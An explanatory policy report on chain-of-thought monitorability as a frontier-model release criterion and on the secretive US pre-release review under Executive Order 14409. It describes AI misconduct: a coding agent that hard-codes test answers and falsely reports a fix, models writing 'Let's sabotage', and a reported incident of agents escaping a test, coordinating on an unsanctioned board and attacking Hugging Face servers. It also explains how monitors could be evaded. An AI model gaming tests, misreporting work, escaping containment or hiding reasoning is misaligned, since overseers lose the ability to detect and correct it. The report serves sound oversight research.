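# Should safety criteria for frontier model release include monitorability, and who should set them?

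## What do monitorability and release criteria mean?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and increasingly sell them as agents, which browse the internet, write and run code, and work through long tasks with little supervision. The British and American governments both test some frontier models before release. Britain does this through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that has tested such models for three years. The United States does it through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body within the standards agency NIST. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

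A release criterion is a rule that helps decide whether a model is released, and in what form. Such a rule might cover monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have. Monitorability matters because an agent with wide access to a bank's systems or a power grid can do a lot of damage by making a mistake or exceeding its instructions, and an overseer who notices in time can stop it. AISI adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

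### How a monitor reads a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, compares the CoT to a scratch pad on which the model writes notes to itself. Each new token depends on the text already written, so the model can use intermediate results from earlier in the CoT.

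Suppose a company gives a coding agent a program with a bug and a set of automatic tests, and asks it to make the tests pass. The agent reasons in its CoT that the bug is hard to find, that the tests check only three inputs, and that a program that simply returned the three expected answers would pass. It edits the program to do that and reports that it has fixed the bug. Someone who read only the report would suspect nothing. Someone who read the edit might spot the trick if they knew the code well enough to see where the three answers came from, but someone who read the CoT would find the plan in plain English.

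Real reasoning traces are sometimes just as explicit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage", and one that wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website.

The reader in such cases is the monitor, which may be a person but is now commonly another AI model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that review an agent's actions, its CoT or both. When the monitor flags something, the surrounding software can block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person. Taylor and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. Monitorability in this sense is different from good behaviour. A model that cheats every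 week is highly monitorable if it is caught every time, and an opaque model may never cheat at all. Monitorability matters because developers cannot yet guarantee good behaviour, and an overseer cannot easily tell whether an opaque model cheats.

CoT is only one kind of evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) notes that monitors could also use actions or activations, the numbers inside the model as it runs, though the company has so far relied on CoT as well. It also matters which text the monitor gets, because the "thinking" a chatbot displays may be a summary. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw trace from the provider's summary of it and from the explanation shown to users. A summary can drop hedging and backtracking that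 would be useful to a monitor, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### Legible, faithful, interpretable, monitorable

Legibility, faithfulness, interpretability and monitorability are different properties, though writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Legibility is whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning. Faithfulness is whether that reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Interpretability is how well researchers can understand that computation by examining the model's internals. Monitorability is whether a monitor given certain information reaches the right verdict.

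A CoT can be partly unfaithful and still let a monitor catch misbehavior. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example writes in its CoT that it will return the three expected answers because the user seems to be in a hurry. Suppose researchers could also show that the user's hurry had no influence, and that the agent cheated because its training had rewarded passing tests by any means. The CoT is then partly unfaithful, because the stated reason is wrong. But the agent still wrote down its plan to cheat, so a monitor looking for cheating will catch it.

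A monitor can also misjudge a trace that contains the information it needs. Li and colleagues had AI models examine code for security flaws. For one of the models, they altered an internal signal associated with the written step of identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they altered random signals. This is modest evidence that the written step had some connection to the model's actual computation. They then gave a jury of three AI judges the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury graded that model's work correctly 42% of the time, while giving every analysis the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time. The jury unanimously passed one analysis that relied on an impossible memory error, though two human reviewers each judged the analysis incorrect. The jury was grading technical correctness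 rather than looking for misconduct, so these figures don't show how often a monitor would miss a cheating agent.

In the second study, a monitor could detect when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, though seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, which weakens the support this result provides.

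Researchers disagree somewhat about how much faithfulness matters. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) include it among five conditions on which CoT monitoring depends: the CoT must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be in readable language, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the monitor must do so better than it would from actions alone. OpenAI researchers argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that establishing faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes.

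The gap is probably smaller than it looks. A monitor can still work when much of the reasoning is unfaithful, as long as the incriminating part is written down, but it may fail if that part is missing. The looser view also has a practical advantage for someone writing a release criterion. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the internal computation directly, so researchers have to infer faithfulness from behaviour. They can measure what a monitor catches and misses more directly, at least in staged cases.

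### Why models write their reasoning down

The position paper by Korbak and colleagues, first circulated in July 2025, is the fullest early argument for protecting CoT. Its authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, UK AISI, independent evaluators and universities, but they wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. Its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

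They give two reasons to expect useful reasoning in the text. The first is necessity. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but not back down. A result that emerges near the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and reads that token back in. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough sequence of dependent steps must at some point pass through the CoT, which serves as working memory.

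Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, people might not be able to understand it, because the model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly do not, because they first learned from an enormous amount of human writing and still use language in similar ways. They call the combined claim the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its CoT as working memory, and by default people can understand that CoT.

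The second reason is propensity. Models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. This is weaker support than necessity, because a habit can change with training or if the model learns that someone is reading. In the coding agent's case, returning three fixed answers is a simple idea that a capable model could probably have without writing anything down, so a monitor that catches this agent is relying on its habit of writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of CoT monitoring's record so far depends on necessity and how much on propensity.

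Even when written reasoning is necessary for a hard task, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and the harmful part might be left out. This necessity also offers little help with harms that take little reasoning. The paper says the most severe risks probably do require a lot of reasoning, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers. It treats this as an open question that is likely to become more pressing as people trust AI systems with higher-stakes work.

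### Why this may not last

Monitorability depends heavily on how developers train reasoning models. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a correct final result and ignores how the model got there. This training doesn't penalise the model for writing a plan to misbehave on its scratch pad, which is a large part of why such plans appear there.

Korbak and colleagues describe four ways the arrangement could break down:

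- More of this outcome-based training could pull the CoT away from readable English, since legibility earns no reward.
- Developers could train the CoT directly, for example to be shorter or to avoid offensive content, and so teach the model to write something other than what drives its decisions.
- Pressure could reach the CoT indirectly. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may change the reasoning too.
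- New designs could let models carry out long reasoning in their internal numbers without writing it out. This is latent reasoning, and it would remove the necessity argument altogether.

By late 2026, others had raised similar concerns. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale, and Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are already weakening in the models that UK AISI tests.

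The position paper recommended that developers build good evaluations of CoT monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a model and report its tests and safeguards), and take the scores into account when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

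The paper did not call for a fixed rule. It allowed that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It also declined to recommend showing users the raw chain of thought (CoT), because the risk of embarrassment could push companies into training it to look safe. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took a similar position, recommending that developers publish evaluations and preferably avoid training the CoT to look nice.

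### What a release criterion contains

To turn an aspiration like "models should be monitorable" into a criterion, someone has to specify five parts. The table does this for one capability criterion and one monitorability criterion, using numbers invented for illustration.

| Part | Capability example | Monitorability example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Skill at breaking into computer systems | How reliably a monitor catches sabotage |
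| Test | Simulated networks to attack | Coding tasks that offer a chance to cheat |
| Threshold | Breaks into more than 3 networks in 10 | Monitor catches at least 95 cheats in 100, with no more than 1 false alarm per 100 honest runs |
| Consequence | Release to vetted customers only | No unsupervised use until the model passes |
| Verifier | Government testers with access to the model | Outside testers with access to the raw CoT |

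The threshold and the verifier are the hard parts in the right-hand column. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear what level of monitorability is enough for safety in a given domain. A monitor's accuracy alone does not settle this, because a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again.

Davies and Bearman observe that an outside verifier cannot reproduce a developer's scores without seeing the traces. Developers have reasons to withhold the traces, since competitors could train their own models on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information.

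Under a disclosure duty, a developer measures a property such as monitorability and reports the result, but does not have to meet a threshold. Davies and Bearman favour this approach, which "would not constrain what developers do, only what they report". They expect published figures to reveal a decline early and to reassure each company that its rivals are also making the sacrifices needed to stay monitorable.

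A gate, by contrast, blocks or restricts release until the model passes. The difference showed in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a substantial fall in CoT monitorability in GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. The position paper's requests are for disclosure, and they leave the decision to each developer's judgement.

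The two example columns also cover different kinds of question. A capability test measures what a model can do, or what it helps a person do. The extra ability a person gains from using the AI is called "uplift", and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requests comment on draft methods for evaluating it. A monitorability test measures whether anyone would notice if the model misused its capabilities. The result depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise the score while the model stays the same. METR, an independent evaluator, suggests in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) using such results to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

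A capability score also cannot stand in for a monitorability score. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that a smaller model given more room to reason could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more compute. A review that tested only capability would rate the two models equally. Executive Order 14409, which set up the American pre-release review, names only a capability, skill in cyber operations.

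## What does the US government check before release, and how much of it is public?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review in which AI companies give the government early access to their most capable models. The only property the order directs officials to measure is skill in cyber operations. The government published the order but withheld the tests, the threshold, the results and the framework that companies follow. People outside a small group therefore cannot tell whether reviewers also look at monitorability.

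### What the order asks for

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to design the review of new models: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI.

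Section 3(a) requires officials to set up a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, so a company can't tell from the text whether its next model will be one.

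Under Section 3(b) of the order, a company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The company can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, although press reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum gap between the release to partners and the public release.

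Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it and Congress has not passed a new one.

The benchmark thus determines which models get reviewed. The order does not specify what reviewers should look for once they have access, or what finding would justify holding a model back. It includes a property to assess, someone to judge it, and a test and a threshold that officials keep secret, but it is not a full release criterion because it sets no consequence for a model's release.

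The order does not mention monitorability or loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system). Section 3 selects models for review by their hacking ability, so a model that hid most of its reasoning would not qualify if it was poor at hacking. Testers may well read an agent's chain of thought while it attacks a simulated network, but the order doesn't call for a record of how much they could follow.

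The closest wording is in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days later. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This standard applies to the government's own use of AI and does not affect whether a company may release a model to the public. The Service sees the order as part of a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety (such as aligning models with human values) to AI security (such as protection from cyberattacks).

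### What happened in June and July

The government intervened against a frontier model before the review existed. Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities set off the process that led to the order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By June the company had Claude Mythos 5 and a publicly accessible version, Claude Fable 5.

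On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, which restricts what American companies can send or share abroad. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described it as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the review's secrecy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

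Mythos 5 came back first, for a limited set of organisations the government had designated as trusted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and the models returned on 1 July, after nineteen days. In the meantime, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The government did not publish the standard the models had to meet.

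On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes the company as saying that it did not want such government access to become the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber.

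The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the other side of politics, on the day that OpenAI announced its limited release. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would have responded to the same request without Anthropic's example. But Anthropic had just lost its two best models at ninety minutes' notice, and it's hard to believe that this didn't affect OpenAI's decision.

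The Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects that the president's officials decide alone, in secret and without clear authority from Congress. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the current administration had not done the preparatory work or hired the experts it needed, and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

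Little in these episodes suggests that monitorability played a role. The reported worry about Fable 5 was security, and the remedy was stronger safeguards. If officials also asked how readable these models' reasoning was, they have not said so publicly.

### Who has seen the framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the cyber benchmark and the coverage threshold, but not the framework itself. The official acknowledged the distinction and said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

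Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House met industry staff to go through the framework, and Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended. But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration mostly left smaller companies and those that build open-source models out of its conversations. Protect Democracy's complaint from the start of September alleges that Congress had not seen the framework.

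Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the August meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps its weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk."

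This is looser than the order, which bases coverage on cyber capability alone. An agent that deceives its overseers could count as a national security risk, and a reviewer who read the phrase that way would have grounds to test monitorability, but the phrase may refer only to hacking.

Most of the other leaked details concern how the government secures a model while it has access. It has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This helps ensure that officials test the real product, but it leaves little time to retrain the model if they find a problem.

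The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release. But a day after the meeting, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding them.

The government had also published no criteria for choosing its trusted partners by early August, when roughly 100 organisations had early access, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, cites a report that within days of the order the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If that is right, the review made the government's testing less visible than before.

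### Attempts to make it public

Americans can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and agencies must release them unless an exemption applies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested the framework in early August. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, then sent requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the programme's legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

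The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

It argues in its complaint that the delay matters because companies release new models every few weeks or months, so each one may go through the review before anyone outside can examine the rules. It also cites a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

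Protect Democracy says that researchers now working on this kind of failure do not know whether the federal review tests for it. The incident also illustrates why monitorability matters, since the investigators depended on being able to read what the agents had written.

More than two dozen organisations joined the call for disclosure on 9 September, in a letter that Gold first reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and Free Press on the left. They argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government, and that it could entrench the biggest AI companies while leaving open-source developers uninformed.

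Within days, the White House's science office released the first records, 132 pages that Protect Democracy shared with the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus. Almost everything was redacted, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He learned little more than that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

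In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. The government had reached an agreement with it that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October the cyber director's office declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site that worked from the government's letter, gives the details. The office had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

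- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May. The government offered this as the record that covers its legal authority.
- Emails to AI companies, and one letter, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access. These make up the other 28 records and run from June to September.

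For the framework, the office claimed exemptions covering national security, information protected by a 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, and the government's internal deliberations and legal advice. For the emails about partners, it also claimed commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn up the list from companies' confidential customer lists.

Some of these claims seem inconsistent with what officials had said earlier. The national security exemption protects classified information, yet in August the White House treated the framework as unclassified. The document may have classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. The exemption for deliberations ordinarily protects advice and drafts that precede a decision, but the White House had called the framework complete. That exemption can also cover communications with the president, however. Bot Mutiny found no court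 ruling on any of these claims.

### The task force and its deadlines

In early October, while the lawsuit continued, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. That is a much wider group than the one that saw the framework. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it told AI companies to report incidents.

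On 3 December the task force's chairs and the leaders of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. One goal is for the companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Another is for them to set minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and a weak source for American policy, but it attributes the information to the White House.

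Oversight could easily include monitorability, so this may be where it is most likely to enter federal policy soon. But the accord is nonbinding, and according to Sputnik, the companies would write the standards themselves. The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because the auditors would start a month before the companies had agreed on the standards.

### What is known and unknown

The table sets out the public record using the five parts of a release criterion, with rows added for results and appeals.

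| Part | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Cyber capability, under the order | Whether reviewers examine anything else, including monitorability |
| Test | A classified benchmark | The tasks, the scoring and how much help the model gets |
| Threshold | The NSA Director decides which models are covered | The level, and what "state-of-the-art" means in the framework |
| Consequence | Government access for up to 30 days, then early access for trusted partners | What finding would delay or restrict a release |
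| Verifier | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which of them has the final say after a model is covered |
| Results | The cases of June and July, which became public through companies and the press | Which models officials have reviewed since, and what they found |
| Appeals | The order creates no right that a company can enforce in court | Whether the framework offers any other way to challenge a decision |

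De Mooy adds that GPT-5.6's limited release showed no outsider knows when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. She proposes that developers be free to launch a model once the period ends, unless the government names a legal authority for restricting it and gives its reasons. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, none of which would reveal how the tests work.

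### Would the reasons for secrecy cover a monitorability test?

The government has good reasons to keep parts of a cyber benchmark secret. The tasks may include working attacks, or reveal which weaknesses in American systems the government already knows about. A foreign intelligence service could use detailed scores to identify the model most worth stealing. According to The Daily Signal, officials have defended keeping the framework secret on national security grounds and because the document is still evolving.

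Many critics accept the argument for classifying the benchmark but not for keeping the rest of the program secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the technical thresholds that make a product subject to export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out their obligations even though the government's assessment methods were classified.

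Hiding the process as well causes problems. Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and a company that the government excludes can't know why, as Protect Democracy argues in its complaint. Businesses that build on frontier models are affected too. Protect Democracy (2026) filed a declaration in which a witness from the company Legion worried that the government could suspend a model "on a moment's notice, under criteria I cannot read". Companies that have read the framework can plan around it, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals. Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

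The national security argument is much weaker for a monitorability test. A typical test gives an agent a coding task with an opportunity to cheat and checks whether a monitor notices. Publishing that method would not teach anyone to carry out a cyberattack. Publication could be riskier if the misconduct in the test is itself a cyberattack, or if the published material lists in detail the behaviours that a particular monitor misses. A low score might also encourage someone who hoped to misuse the model. But OpenAI chose to disclose the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, so at least one leading developer thinks it can publish this kind of information.

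Gaming is a more serious problem. If the government published the exact tasks, a developer could train its model to write out its plans clearly on similar tasks, and the model would pass while its reasoning became harder to follow elsewhere. The tasks could also end up by accident in the text used to train new models. A model might then recognise the test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. This is a strong reason to keep the tasks private and replace them regularly.

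The reason for keeping test tasks secret doesn't justify hiding the rest of the test. A government could announce that a monitor must catch a certain share of cheating without exceeding a certain rate of false alarms, and still keep every task secret. Developers would then aim for that threshold, as intended.

Trade secrets are also a concern, mainly for the evidence a test produces. Reviewers would need to see the model's raw chain of thought, but the public would not, and developers have reason to keep it from competitors. Section 3(b) already requires confidentiality and intellectual-property protection when the government gets access to a model, and those protections could extend to the chain of thought. Officials could then publish an overall score without releasing it.

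The argument that the document is still evolving would apply to any monitorability test for years, because the methods are so new. That is a reason to publish drafts, as NIST did with its methods for measuring uplift.

Outside scrutiny is also more valuable for a new method, whose designers are more likely to have made mistakes. Readers know how poorly the AI jury did in Li and colleagues' study because the researchers published its results alongside a simple comparison. If a classified monitorability test relied on an equally poor monitor, far fewer people could notice.

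## Can monitorability be measured well enough to test for?

Unlike the government's cyber benchmark, the leading tests of monitorability are mostly public. OpenAI researchers introduced them in December 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The suite has 13 evaluations across 24 test environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Some deal with cheating, lying, bias or flattery of the user. A "neutral" group covers ordinary problem-solving in which the model does nothing wrong.

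In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the suite's datasets and the code for computing the main score, but held back tests that rely on private or restricted data (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). It also published a program that shows how the pieces fit together. That program runs on mock outputs, and OpenAI does not plan to maintain it, so a government tester would have to build its own software for running real models. OpenAI hoped that other developers would start to report monitorability too, and at least one has, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

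### Three kinds of test

In all the tests, a model works on a task, and a monitor reads some of what the model wrote and makes a judgement about its behaviour that researchers can check by other means. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), which reports results from six of the tests on twelve models, describes an example of each kind.

**Intervention tests** change one thing in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. One test uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The model answers each question many times, sometimes with a hint that points to a particular answer. If it picks that answer more often with the hint, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor should be able to find signs of this in the CoT.

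**Process tests** require the monitor to work out how the model solved a problem. For a set of physics questions, annotators have listed the theorems that lead to the right answer. The monitor reads the CoT and names the theorems the model applied. The score is the share of correct answers for which the monitor finds at least one complete route to the solution.

In **outcome-property tests**, the monitor predicts something about the model's final response without seeing it. In a test called Flaky Tools, researchers give the model a question about a chart but remove the chart. The monitor reads the CoT and predicts whether the model will bluff or admit that it can't see the chart.

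Outcome-property tests come closest to what a regulator would care about because they can target misconduct directly, but they only work if the model sometimes misbehaves. Process tests work even on a perfectly behaved model, but detecting that a model used a particular theorem is very different from detecting sabotage. OpenAI says it is an open question how well neutral tests like these predict real-world failures.

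### The score

The suite's main metric is g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which adopts the metric, gives it as a simple product:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of guilty cases that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which explains the name.)

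Suppose a coding agent cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 5 of the honest ones. Its score is the share of cheating runs it flags times the share of honest runs it doesn't, or 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25 on average.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when misconduct is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs are cheats, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The monitor from the last example catches 80 of the cheats but wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, so it is right about 95% of the time. The monitor that never flags anything therefore has the higher accuracy, even though it catches no cheats and its g-mean² is zero.

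However, g-mean² doesn't measure how many of the alarms are real. In this example, only 80 of the monitor's 575 alarms are cheats, or about one in seven. If half the runs were cheats, nearly all the alarms would be real, but the score would still be 0.76. A monitor that caught 95% of cheats and wrongly flagged 20% of honest runs would also score 0.76, although it would give its reviewers far more false alarms. A regulator would want the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, along with an estimate of how often the misconduct happens in real use, which staged tasks can't supply.

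Intervention tests need a more complicated version of the metric, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 runs with it. The hint raised the rate from 20% to 80%, which Guan and colleagues call a total effect of 60 points, so it accounts for about three-quarters (60 ÷ 80) of the 24 runs, or 18. If the monitor flags 15 of the 24, its score is 15 out of 18, or 83%. Nobody can tell which 18 runs were due to the hint, so the score in effect counts all 15 flagged runs as if they were among them.

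*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that the score then combines that figure with the geometric mean of two true-negative rates, one from runs without the hint and one from runs with it. The test counts only influences that change the outcome. If a hint led the model to consider sabotage and then decide against it, the test would not measure whether the monitor noticed.

Other researchers have changed the formula. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a "monitorability score" that leaves out the true-negative rate, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score. Van Deventer and colleagues report the geometric mean without squaring it for their outcome-property test, which would turn a score of 0.76 into 0.87. Either choice is fine for research, but two developers could publish figures under the same name that aren't comparable,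 so a release criterion would have to specify the formula.

### How small a decline could a reviewer detect?

Suppose a reviewer collects 200 episodes in which the model cheats, and the monitor catches 180 of them, or 90%. Another 200 episodes would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so the true detection rate is probably between 86% and 94%.

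Comparing two models is harder, because both figures are uncertain. With 200 cheats from each model, a measured fall of less than about 6 points could easily be chance, and a reviewer has about an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, the reviewer needs nearly 700 cheats per model, and for a fall from 90% to 88%, about 3,800. A decline of a point or two with each new model would go unnoticed for several releases unless the reviewer also looked at the longer trend.

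A fixed threshold has the same problem. The earlier example criterion required a monitor to catch at least 95 cheats in 100. A reviewer can be 95% confident that a monitor meets this standard only if it misses no more than 4 of the 200 cheats. A monitor whose true rate was exactly 95% would miss about 10 and fail. The criterion also allowed one false alarm per 100 honest runs. The reviewer would need about 300 honest runs without a single false alarm to be equally confident that a monitor meets that limit.

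These calculations are optimistic because they treat every episode as independent. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so 200 runs spread across 20 tasks give a reviewer less information than 200 runs across 200 tasks.

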